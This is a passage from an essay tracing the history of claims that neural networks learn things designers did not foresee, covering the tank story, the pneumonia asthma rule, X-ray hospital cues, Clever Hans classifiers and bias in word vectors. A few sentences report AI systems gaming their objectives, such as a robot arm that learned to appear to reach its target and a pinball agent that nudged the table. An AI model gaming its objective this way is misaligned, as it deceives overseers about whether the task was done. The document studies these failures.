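possible concepts. Each labelled picture eliminates half of those that remain. After 100 labelled pictures, exactly half of the surviving concepts still say "tank" for any picture not yet seen, and half say "no tank". The examples alone therefore settle nothing about new pictures. What settles it is the learner's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some concepts over others.

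Yudkowsky mainly concluded that a system can learn the wrong concept. In Hibbard's design, a wrong concept becomes a wrong goal, because the engineers set the system to pursue the concept it learned. Yudkowsky also concluded that past success guarantees nothing when the conditions of use differ even slightly from those of training. He ended the post with a separate point about objectives, that even an AI with exactly the right concept of a smile would be dangerous, because it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

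He left open the possibility that people could understand a network's contents. He wrote that the concept an AI picks depends on how it performs induction, which its designers could in principle study. In his 2006 email, he warned of danger "if you do not understand" how the AI is classifying its examples, which implies that someone might understand. He came closest to the unforeseen-contents claim when he wrote that people have not imagined most of the borderline cases the future will bring. But that limit concerns what designers know about the future and their own values, and it would remain even if they could read the network perfectly.

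He also didn't use the story to argue that a system might have abilities its designers don't know about. In his scenario, the AI behaves well while it is weak and can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, then turns dangerous once it is powerful. The programmers are wrong about its goal, whether or not they know how powerful it has become.

Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012) acknowledges in a footnote that the story may be apocryphal, but says that such failures are a major practical concern. In a commentary printed with it, Allen complained that the story "hardly enlightens" and that the chapter gave engineers no practical advice. MIRI's 2016 research agenda still retold the story.

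### Branwen's reply

Branwen looked for a source because he thought the story would be useful to AI safety, but he ended up advising people to stop telling it. He thinks that dataset bias (accidental patterns in how people collected the data) is real but that the story exaggerates it. He also asked whether a 2017 network could make the same mistake, and gave several technical reasons why it probably would not.

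His first reason is normalization. Engineers usually rescale the brightness $x$ of each pixel before training:

$$x' = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and spread of that one picture, a uniformly brighter copy comes out identical to the original, which removes the brightness cue. But engineers often use the average and spread of the whole collection, which leaves the sunny pictures brighter than the cloudy ones.

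The second is data augmentation, in which engineers train on altered copies of each picture. If they brighten and darken the copies at random, brightness stops predicting the answer. This works well for brightness, but engineers have to think of brightness first. Branwen himself lists Tom Dietterich's insect classifier, which relied on bubbles, and standard augmentation does not move bubbles from one insect's picture to another's.

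He also points to large and varied datasets. A network that has to recognize a thousand kinds of object in pictures from many photographers cannot easily find one trick that works for all of them, and engineers with little data usually start from such a network. Another case on his list counts against this argument. In a 2017 contest to identify fish from photographs taken on fishing boats, one entrant started from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures. It solved the problem almost immediately because the kind of fish could be predicted from the boat, but it then failed on the contest's validation pictures.

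There is better evidence for his remaining argument, that engineers would catch the mistake. They can make a heatmap of the parts of a picture that affect the network's answer, which is how Dietterich's group discovered the bubbles. In 2017 Henderson and Rothe, citing Yudkowsky's version of the story, tried this on a standard network with a picture of a tank. Covering the treads affected the network's answer, while covering the sky made little difference. However, their network had not learned from biased tank photographs, so the test shows that the tool works but doesn't show that the mistake is unlikely.

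Branwen therefore seems right about the narrow claim that a network trained with the usual precautions is unlikely to reach the field if it only measures brightness. His broader claim, that the general problem is not especially serious or common, has less support. He asks why, if the problem were serious or common, people cannot name many deployed systems that dataset bias made entirely useless. That test is too strict. Torralba and Efros reported in 2011 that a car recognizer trained on ImageNet fell from 57% to 36% when tested on cars from another collection. The recognizer used an older method, not a neural network. Branwen is reassured that it still worked to some extent, but it had lost more than a third of its accuracy.

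He also objects that the story distracts people from wrong objectives. Dataset bias tends to correct itself, he argues, because a system's mistakes become new examples to learn from. But a wrong objective gets worse as the system gets better at pursuing it, and more data doesn't fix it. In one of his examples, a man rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for speed and penalized it for hitting its bumpers, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back.

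The self-correction only happens if someone notices the mistakes and supplies the right answers. The objection also applies better to the textbook versions than to Yudkowsky's, in which the learned concept is itself the objective. Branwen's list includes a small real example of a learned concept used this way. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot arm got its reward from a second network trained to predict human judgments of the arm's performance. The arm learned to stop between the camera and its target, where it only appeared to be in the right place. Anyone making Yudkowsky's argument could have used this case instead of the tanks.

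### Arguing from something that did not happen

Fraser wrote that the story might be apocryphal but that this did not really matter. For some purposes he was right, because Yudkowsky's count of concepts is just as valid if nobody ever photographed a tank, and an invented example can show that a failure is possible.

An invented example cannot show how often the failure happens, how much it reduces accuracy or how people detect it. Branwen adds that researchers building tools to find such failures need real cases to test them on. The story also makes detection look easy, since in most versions someone eventually looks at the photographs and notices the weather. Documented shortcuts in X-ray and photo classifiers are better evidence on all these points.

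The loss is greater for the unforeseen-contents claim, because what probably did happen is evidence against it. Fredkin suspected the cue as soon as he heard the talk, before anyone had seen a failure, and Philco's engineers had already taken steps to remove brightness. Dietterich's insects support the claim better. He knew the tank story, but his group still made what he called the oldest mistake in the book. His advice afterwards was to "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for".

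## Hidden predictors in medical and image classifiers

Dietterich's advice to randomize works better for insects under a microscope than for patients. A hospital cannot randomly choose which pneumonia patients to send home, because some would die. A pneumonia model therefore has to learn from the records of patients whom doctors treated as they thought best. In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained several models on such records, and at least one learned a pattern that could have led to patients' deaths.

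### The asthma rule

The project aimed to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. Its main dataset covered 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

Rich Caruana, then at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on the neural networks in a study of predicting pneumonia patients' risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the networks were the most accurate models in the study. Another system learned if-then rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

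*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) gives the fullest account of what happened next. The team asked the project's doctors about the rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them aggressively, sometimes in intensive care. This care worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other patients.

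The models had learned the first of these two quantities, while the hospital needed the second:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{findings, usual care}) \qquad P(\text{death} \mid \text{findings, care at home})$$

Asthmatics have a low risk of dying from pneumonia when they receive the usual care, but their risk may be very high without it. A held-out test cannot reveal this difference, because the test patients also received the usual care. Asthma is an unusual shortcut because it fails when people act on it. If doctors sent asthmatics home because the model predicted a low risk, they would remove the treatment that kept the risk low. Caruana points out that an insurer could safely use the same prediction to estimate next year's costs.

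### From one bad rule to unknown others

The team decided against using the network on patients. Their reasoning went roughly like this:

1. The rule system and the network learned from the same records.
2. The rule system learned that asthma lowers risk.
3. The network was more accurate, so it had probably learned this too.
4. A hospital that used the network to decide admissions might therefore send asthmatics home.
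5. The team could fix this, because they knew about it.
6. They knew about it only because a readable system had happened to learn it. The network might have learned other dangerous patterns that the rule system had missed, and nobody could read the network to check.

Caruana and colleagues list several ways to repair the asthma problem, such as retraining the network without asthmatics. But they worried, for example, that pregnant women might also have received especially good care, in which case the network might recommend sending them home. This concern led them to prefer logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each finding a weight and adds up the weights. It had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

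Step 3 is the weakest because nobody looked inside the network. Caruana's confidence also varied. In 2015 he and his co-authors wrote that the networks had "certainly" learned the pattern. In February 2017 he was "pretty sure", and that August he wrote "probably" in the slides for a talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*. A more accurate model doesn't necessarily learn every pattern that a less accurate one does, but logistic regression had also learned this one, so it would be surprising if the network had not.

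Caruana's complaint is close to the unforeseen-contents claim, but that claim is about what designers can know before training. He complains that they could not list a neural network's contents even after training. He comes closer to the claim in the August slides, where he writes that "most data has unexpected landmines" and that the data are much too difficult to understand fully. If people cannot fully understand the data, they cannot predict everything a model will learn from it. These remarks meet the conditions for a contemporary reading, and they are better grounded than similar ones by teachers who told the tank story, because the model and the data existed.

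He did not think the problem was hopeless. He blamed the data and the training signal rather than the learning algorithm, and his remedy was a model that experts could read and edit. He worried about how the network predicted who would die, and did not suggest that it might have unknown abilities.

### Chest pain and heart disease

Two decades later, Caruana and his colleagues trained a readable model on the same 14,199 patients. It extends logistic regression by replacing each weight with a curve:

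$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, $\beta_0$ sets the average risk, each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one finding changes the risk, and each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of findings. Doctors can see every curve on a graph and every pair on a heat map. For example, a patient with a total score of −2.2 has a predicted risk of about 10%. Adding a finding that contributes −0.3 lowers the risk to about 7.6%, and a doctor who objects to that contribution can set it to zero.

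The readable model had learned that asthma lowers risk, and that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain do too. The original project had not noticed the last two patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care, but said this needed further investigation. In his 2017 accounts, Caruana instead names chest pain and heart disease, and says he believes the old network had learned both. This supports step 6, since the data did contain more patterns of the same kind, but it is indirect evidence about the network.

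The new, readable model lost little or no accuracy. The usual measure in this field is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The readable model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a common but hard-to-read method.

The researchers also learned about the records by reading the model. Its curve for heart rate looked strange, and they found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the data had entered normal rates as zero, the same code used for missing rates.

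A readable model still needs interpretation, because its curves show correlations, and adding or removing one finding can change the curves for others. A large model is also hard to read in full. The same team built a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms, and in the paper they illustrated it with the top six terms for each of three patients.

### What the older papers record

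The asthma story is much better known from Caruana's later accounts than from anything the project published at the time.

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe the rule learner in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. They list asthma as one of its inputs and print two sample rules, neither of which involves asthma. They also warn that the data cover only hospitalized patients, so any model built on them assumes that low-risk patients would do equally well at home. That assumption fails for asthmatics. The researchers foresaw this kind of mistake before anyone had found an example, as far as the published papers show.

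Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, repeat the assumption and suggest testing it in a trial in which only some doctors, chosen at random, get the model's advice. They also call the black-box nature of neural networks a weakness, since it is hard to see what a trained network has learned or to add medical knowledge to it. They mention neither the asthma rule nor a decision to reject the network. The network had little advantage in their tests, where the error rates of all eight methods were within one percentage point of each other. The rule-based models were readable, but they had 204 rules on average, and somebody still had to spot the bad one.

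In a later paper, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, including Caruana, used a second set of records, on 2,287 patients treated in hospital or at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.851 for the rules and 0.774 for logistic regression. They estimated that following the network's advice in American emergency departments could save $1.479 billion a year, but called this preliminary and wanted experiments to validate it. The network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, including 132 who had been treated in hospital. They assumed that those 132 would have done just as well at home. Asthma appears in the paper only in a list of the variables, and none of the 35 rules in the final rule system used it.

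This also affects how much accuracy the team gave up. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues quoted a wide gap, 0.86 for the network against 0.77 for logistic regression, which matches the second set of records. On the first set, where the asthma rule probably came from, they put the gap at about 0.02.

| Part of the story | Papers of 1995, 1997 and 2005 | Paper of 2015 | Talks of 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
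| Neural networks are hard to inspect | Yes (1997) | Yes | Yes |
| A rule system learned that asthma lowers risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| The team rejected the network for this reason | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asthmatics sought care sooner | No | No | Yes |
| Chronic lung disease also lowered predicted risk | No | Yes | No |
| Chest pain also lowered predicted risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Heart disease also lowered predicted risk | No | No | Yes |

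Caruana's story is still better supported than the tank story. He was there, and the pattern reappeared when his team trained a new model on the old records. Only the decision and the reason for it rest on his memory. The lack of any mention of them in the 1990s is weak evidence against him, because researchers often leave such decisions out of papers about accuracy. But the inference from the asthma rule to other, unknown patterns did not appear in print until 2015.

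### X-ray networks and the hospitals behind the pictures

Caruana's remedy works for tables with named columns. An X-ray is a grid of pixels, and a doctor would learn nothing from a curve showing how risk depends on one pixel.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, tested neural networks that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The 158,323 X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on NIH X-rays, Mount Sinai X-rays or both, then compared each one's results on new X-rays from the same source with its results on X-rays from elsewhere.

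In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on images from places they weren't trained on. The NIH network did worse at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai network did worse at NIH, and the network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places but 0.815 on images from Indiana. In the other two comparisons, the networks trained on a single source showed no significant drop in Indiana. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Indiana collection had just 39 images with pneumonia, too few to detect a modest drop.

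Zech and colleagues suspected that the networks were using the hospital as a clue. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's pictures but only 1.2% of NIH's. If a model ignores the lungs and simply ranks every Mount Sinai picture above every NIH one, its AUC is

$$\frac{1 + t - f}{2}$$

where $t$ is the share of pneumonia pictures that come from Mount Sinai and $f$ is the share of the other pictures that do. In the full collection these are 0.915 and 0.201, which gives 0.857. On the test pictures the researchers measured 0.861.

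The researchers then trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Its clues included the small labels that radiographers use to mark a patient's left or right side. The result shows that the X-rays contain this information, but not that the pneumonia networks used it, because the researchers trained this network specifically to find it. For the same reason, the result is a poor example of an unforeseen ability.

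In their last experiment, they assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and 5% of whom had pneumonia, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from the hospitals it was trained on. When one hospital had roughly ten times the other's rate, the network did better on new images from those two hospitals but did not improve on images from Indiana. This is hard to explain unless the network was relying on which hospital an image came from.

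Some of the drop in the original comparisons may have other causes. Curators labelled the Indiana X-rays by hand, while two programs labelled the others from radiologists' reports, so "pneumonia" may not have meant quite the same thing in every dataset. Zech and colleagues say they could not assess every factor that differs between hospitals.

The researchers concluded that tests at the hospitals that supplied the training data may overstate how well a network will do in practice, and that developers should test it at other hospitals first. They had guessed the cue and designed an experiment to confirm it, and they did not argue that the problem was impossible to predict.

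The problem has persisted in models newer than the networks of 2018. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that leading general-purpose models often answered questions about medical images correctly even without the images.

### The horse tag and the huskies

Outside medicine, the best documented case of a hidden cue involves photographs of horses. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used heatmaps to examine two systems trained on PASCAL VOC, a photo collection that researchers had long used to compare image classifiers. The heatmaps showed that one system relied on the bottom left corner to identify horses, because about a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag of a horse-photography archive there.

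Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues showed in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019) that the system relied on the tag to recognize horses. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the system no longer recognized the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the system classified the car as a horse. They named such systems after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reading its questioners' body language.

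The system that relied on the tag used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarizes small patches of a picture, rather than a neural network. The neural network in the comparison, which had already been trained on a much larger collection of pictures, relied mostly on the horse and rider. The case is therefore poor evidence that neural networks are especially prone to using cues like the tag, though it is good evidence that such a cue can go unnoticed in a popular benchmark for years.

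Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that accuracy scores can't distinguish a sound strategy from a Clever Hans one, and that researchers need to look at explanations. Since nobody can check thousands of heatmaps by eye, their 2019 method groups similar heatmaps so that a person can review a few typical examples. This helps with the problem in Caruana's step 6, because the reviewer doesn't have to guess the cue beforehand. The reviewer still has to recognize the cue in the heatmaps, which is easier with a printed tag than with a faint difference in texture.

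In a famous experiment from *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They picked 20 training pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, to find out whether people would notice the problem. The result is often misreported as something the researchers discovered in an existing network.

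The researchers showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Two of the answers were mistakes: one picture showed a wolf without snow, and the other a husky with snow. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw which parts of the pictures had determined the answers, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment is evidence that explanations help people find a fault, but it cannot show how often such faults occur, because the researchers introduced this one deliberately.

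The same paper has a better example of an unplanned cue. A classifier that separated online posts about atheism from those about Christianity labeled 94% of held-out posts correctly, partly because it relied on words such as "Posting" in the message headers.

### Searching for unknown unknowns

In separate work, researchers looked for such faults without examining the model's internals. They borrowed the phrase "unknown unknowns" for cases where a model is confident and wrong, so the user can't tell from its output that it is wrong.

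In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015) designed a game in which they paid people to find examples that a classifier would get wrong, and paid more the more confident the classifier was. Players found more errors than the usual methods did, and many of the errors belonged to whole categories that the model had missed.

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), including Caruana, automated part of the search. Their example is a classifier trained only on black dogs and on white or brown cats, which therefore confidently labels a white dog as a cat. Their method groups new pictures that look alike and get similar confidence scores, has a person label a few from each group, and then directs more of the labeling to groups where errors turn up.

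Neither method would have caught the asthma rule if the people checking it had used the hospital records. Both methods detect confident predictions that turn out to be wrong, but the model's confident predictions were right because asthmatics in the records usually survived. To find the fault, someone had to ask what would happen if doctors acted on the prediction.

Dietterich argued in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), based on his presidential address to the main American association for AI research, that no AI system can have a complete model of the world, so designers should prepare for things the model leaves out. Among other measures, he suggested using several different models together and watching for unusual inputs. His argument is that designers can't list everything a system will encounter. It has much less bearing on what the system has learned, although a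 designer who accepts the first limit may find it easy to believe that they can't list all of that either.

### What long-term-risk writers noticed

Dietterich had the clearest link to writers on long-term risk, since MIRI's 2016 agenda used his insect example. There is little sign that those writers discussed the pneumonia network, the horse tag or the hospital X-rays before 2020, though some relevant comments in forum posts may well have gone unnoticed. The research agendas of 2015 and 2016 used other examples, and the X-ray study came out after all of them.

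One partial exception is a public list, begun in 2018 by the DeepMind safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, of systems that exploited gaps in their objectives. It includes a skin-cancer classifier that had learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer, because doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them. It also includes an agent from Lapuschkin's 2019 paper that scored endlessly at a pinball video game by nudging the table. Krakovna has kept adding to the list, so she may not have known of a given entry before 2020. Either way, she presents these examples as cases of wrong objectives, which is a different lesson from Caruana's.

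Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*, published in October 2020, brought the pneumonia case to a wide audience interested in AI alignment. It retells the case at the start of a chapter on transparency.

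## Social bias learned by word vectors and image recognition

In notes for a 2017 talk on the pneumonia network, Caruana listed race and gender alongside asthma. A model can learn a real pattern from any of these variables that people would not want it to act on. He wrote that deleting the asthma variable would not solve the problem. He advised keeping such variables in the data, using a model people can read, and editing out the effects they object to. This makes sense for race partly because other variables can stand in for it. A lending model that never sees an applicant's race can learn much the same pattern from postcodes, where people may not think to look for it.

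The advice assumes that the data have a column for gender. Ordinary text has none, but programs trained on it still learn about gender.

### A gender direction in word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers, typically 300, that a program gives to a word based on which other words tend to appear near it. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors. In the mid-2010s, engineers used ready-made vectors as a sort of dictionary for search engines and other language software.

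Researchers had found that they could do arithmetic with these vectors. Suppose, with made-up vectors of only two numbers, that "man" is (1, 1), "woman" is (1, −1), "king" is (5, 1) and "queen" is (5, −1). Then

$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} = (5, 1) - (1, 1) + (1, -1) = (5, -1)$$

which is "queen". This solves the puzzle "man is to king as woman is to what?", although nobody had trained the vectors on analogies.

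In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) tried such puzzles on vectors trained on Google News articles with word2vec, a small neural network. The answers they got included the one in the title and "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse".

The puzzle exaggerates the bias because its rules exclude the word given, so "computer programmer" could not be the answer. In the made-up example, a neutral "programmer" at (2, 0) would produce the point (2, −2), and the nearest permitted word would probably be one associated with women.

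Bolukbasi and colleagues had better evidence of bias than the example in their paper's title. They generated 150 pairs of words whose vectors differ in roughly the same way as those of "she" and "he", and had ten American crowd workers judge each pair. At least half the workers considered 29 of the pairs stereotyped, such as nurse and surgeon, and 72 appropriate, such as queen and king. The researchers also subtracted one vector from the other in ten pairs such as "she" and "he", and found that a single direction, $g$, accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 327 occupation words had an average overlap with $g$ of only 0.08, although some words had a large overlap.

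To remove it, they subtracted from each supposedly neutral word $w$ the part that lies along $g$, then restored the vector to length 1:

$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

Bolukbasi and colleagues also evened out pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Afterwards the workers judged 6% of the generated pairs stereotyped, down from 19%, and the vectors did about as well as before on standard tests. This is close to Caruana's advice, since they found the learned effect and edited it. But somebody has to decide which bias to look for and which words should be neutral, and the researchers call the choice of neutral words subjective. They also noticed strong racial stereotypes in the same vectors and left them for future work.

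They also admitted that they could not properly measure indirect bias, such as "receptionist" being closer to "softball" than to "football". In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that much of this bias remained after the correction. Stereotypically female words were still close to each other, so a program could recover the old associations from a word's neighbours.

### A test borrowed from psychology

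Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted the Implicit Association Test in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (*Science*, 2017). Psychologists use the test to time how quickly people pair concepts. For example, people pair flowers with pleasant words faster than they do insects.

Vectors have no reaction times, so the researchers used the cosine of the angle between two vectors, a measure of how similar they are. For a word $w$ and two sets of attribute words, $A$ (say, pleasant words) and $B$ (unpleasant ones), they computed

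$$s(w, A, B) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

They then compared two sets of target words, $X$ (flowers) and $Y$ (insects):

$$d = \frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x \in X} s(x, A, B) - \operatorname*{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y, A, B)}{\operatorname*{std\,dev}_{w \in X \cup Y} s(w, A, B)}$$

A $d$ of 0 means no difference, and the highest possible value is 2. They used GloVe vectors, which come from counts of nearby words in 840 billion words of web text rather than from a neural network. They reproduced every human bias they tested, including these:

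| Association | $d$ in people | $d$ in word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics with male words, arts with female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science with male words, arts with female | 1.47 | 1.24 |
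| Young people's names with pleasant words, old people's with unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

Caliskan and colleagues warned that the two columns are not directly comparable, because the "subjects" in their test are words, not people. According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the test also systematically overestimates bias.

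Another result does not depend on those effect sizes. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the association between a job's name and female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that job who were women. Nobody had trained the vectors on labour statistics. The researchers counted the vectors as containing a fact if some algorithm could extract it from them. This resembles the current practice in capability elicitation of reading an ability out of a model's internal activity, but the researchers drew no conclusion about hidden abilities. They suggested that psychologists might use the vectors to find undocumented prejudices, so the lesson they drew was that the method is more powerful than expected.

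### Surprising or inevitable

Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote as though they had discovered the bias in word vectors. They said that hundreds or thousands of papers had used the vectors, but none had recognized "how blatantly sexist" they were. They added that one might have hoped for little bias in Google News, since many of its writers are professional journalists. But they were surprised mainly that other researchers had missed the bias, though they credited Ben Schmidt with describing it independently in a 2015 blog post. They attributed the bias to stereotypes in society, and concluded that machine learning could amplify those stereotypes and that engineers should err on the side of neutrality.

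Caliskan and her co-authors thought the result was unavoidable, and called their 2016 draft *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. Narayanan announced it in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology-policy centre, and wrote that human-like bias in AI "may be surprising, but we consider it inevitable". Bryson (2016) explained on her blog that if a word's meaning is just how people use it, a system that learns meanings from text will learn their prejudices too.

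Narayanan opposed editing the vectors because he thought removing bias also removes meaning. He wanted a separate part of the system to control how it acts on what it has learned, as people can learn not to act on their own prejudices. In the comments, Hal Daumé III objected that "doctor" may be correlated with men without maleness being part of what the word means. Bryson conceded that saying all bias is meaning might go too far. The practical advice still holds despite this objection, since a system may need to know that most nurses are women to understand a text, even if it should never use that fact to rank job applicants.

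The evidence mostly supports the view that the bias was predictable, in that anyone who had tested one set of word vectors could have made a good guess about the next. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared word2vec with GloVe, which uses a different method and was trained on different text, and found that the gender leanings of occupation words agreed closely (correlation 0.81). The 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained on identical data differed far more from one another on the hardest sentences.

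Without testing word vectors, it was hard to guess which biases they had learned. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", because writers mention what is unusual. A designer who counted word pairs would have wrongly expected "nurse" to lean male. In 2019, *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* stated that one would "easily hypothesise" that AI inherits bias from language, but this was two or three years after results had shown that it does.

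*What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) comes closest to the claim that networks learn things no one foresaw. It describes a program that searches word vectors for biases without being given a list of them. An expert in the United States writing such a list may not think to include caste discrimination, so a bias against certain Indian surnames could go unnoticed. The researchers knew that the vectors would contain prejudice but did not assume that they could name every kind. They thought that a search could find the kinds they had missed, and that finding nothing would be evidence that the vectors were free of bias.

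### Photographs of people

In 2015 the software engineer Jacky Alciné complained on Twitter that Google Photos, which labels users' pictures automatically, had labelled him and a friend as gorillas. Google apologized. Yonatan Zunger, one of its senior engineers, replied that the company was working on which words to avoid when labelling pictures of people, and on recognizing dark-skinned faces better.

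Google never published a full account of the cause, so the case does not show what the network had learned. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) provide firmer evidence about a related task in *Gender Shades*. They tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female, using official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a standard six-point scale, which the researchers split into lighter and darker halves.

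| Group | Share of the test | Microsoft errors | Face++ errors | IBM errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Poor photographs could have caused some of the gap, since the African pictures varied more in lighting and pose. The researchers checked this by testing only the pictures from the South African parliament, which were consistent and showed people of many skin tones. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in these pictures and made no other mistakes.

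An ordinary held-out test could easily have hidden the differences in error rates between groups. In IJB-A, a US government collection of faces, 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If IBM's error rate for each group had stayed the same, its overall error rate on that mix would have been about 5% instead of 12.1%.

Buolamwini and Gebru treated the accuracy gap as a problem of measurement and accountability, not as a discovery about what networks contain. Earlier studies had already found that face recognition was less accurate for women and Black people. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that darker skin might go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data, but they could not look inside the programs, and the companies did not say what data they had used. The researchers argued that companies should report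 accuracy for each subgroup and work to close the gaps, and that people need ways to give consent and seek redress.

### How safety writers used these cases

Stuart Russell, the founder of CHAI, discusses Google Photos in *Human Compatible* (2019) as an error in how the designers set costs. A labelling program has to choose a label even when it is unsure. If $p_j$ is the probability that the true label is $j$, and $C_{ij}$ is the cost of answering $i$ when the truth is $j$, the best choice is the label $i$ with the lowest expected cost:

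$$\sum_j p_j \, C_{ij}$$

Suppose a network estimates a 60% chance that a picture shows a gorilla and a 40% chance that it shows a person. If all mistakes are equally bad, "gorilla" is the better answer. If calling a person a gorilla is 1,000 times worse than the reverse, the network should answer "gorilla" only when it estimates the chance of a gorilla at more than 99.9%.

Russell thinks it "almost certain" that Google treated all errors as equally serious, though he grants that nobody outside the company knows exactly how the mistake happened. With thousands of labels, there are millions of ways to mistake one for another, too many to rate individually. He would have the program treat how serious each mistake is as uncertain, ask its designers which mistakes are worse, and sometimes decline to label an image. Google apparently adopted a cruder version of this approach. By early 2018, Google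 Photos reportedly would not label even a clear picture of a gorilla.

Russell blames the objective and leaves out what the network had learned. He separates perception, which should be as accurate as possible, from the decision to post a label. But weighting some errors more heavily would not explain why the network gave "gorilla" a high probability. If the training data had too few dark-skinned faces, Russell's remedy would prevent the insult but leave the program worse at recognizing Black people. *Gender Shades* makes that explanation plausible, although it tested a different task and did not include Google. Zunger promised two repairs, one to the labeling decision and one to the recognition of dark-skinned faces.

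Russell then applies the lesson to future AI. He writes that engineers usually correct a bad objective by trial and error, but that machines with more intelligence and global impact "will not allow us that luxury".

Shah's Alignment Newsletter filed fairness papers under near-term concerns, but he sometimes connected them to AI alignment. In 2018 he summarized a study of bank lending, which found that imposing a standard fairness rule can leave a disadvantaged group worse off over time. This seemed to him related to aligning AI with human values, because the rule was a stand-in for helping the group, and optimizing a stand-in can defeat its purpose. The same year he covered a Google contest in which entrants trained image classifiers on pictures mostly from North America and Europe, and the organizers tested them on pictures from elsewhere. The sharp distribution shift interested him, and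 he hoped some solutions would work in other settings. He was looking for methods and parallels that safety researchers could use, and he did not conclude in either entry that designers cannot know what a network contains.

### One problem or two

In a June 2016 opinion piece for *The New York Times*, the researcher Kate Crawford listed the Google Photos case among the harms AI was already causing and called worry about superintelligent machines a distraction from them. *Concrete Problems*, which appeared the same month, mentioned fairness only in passing.

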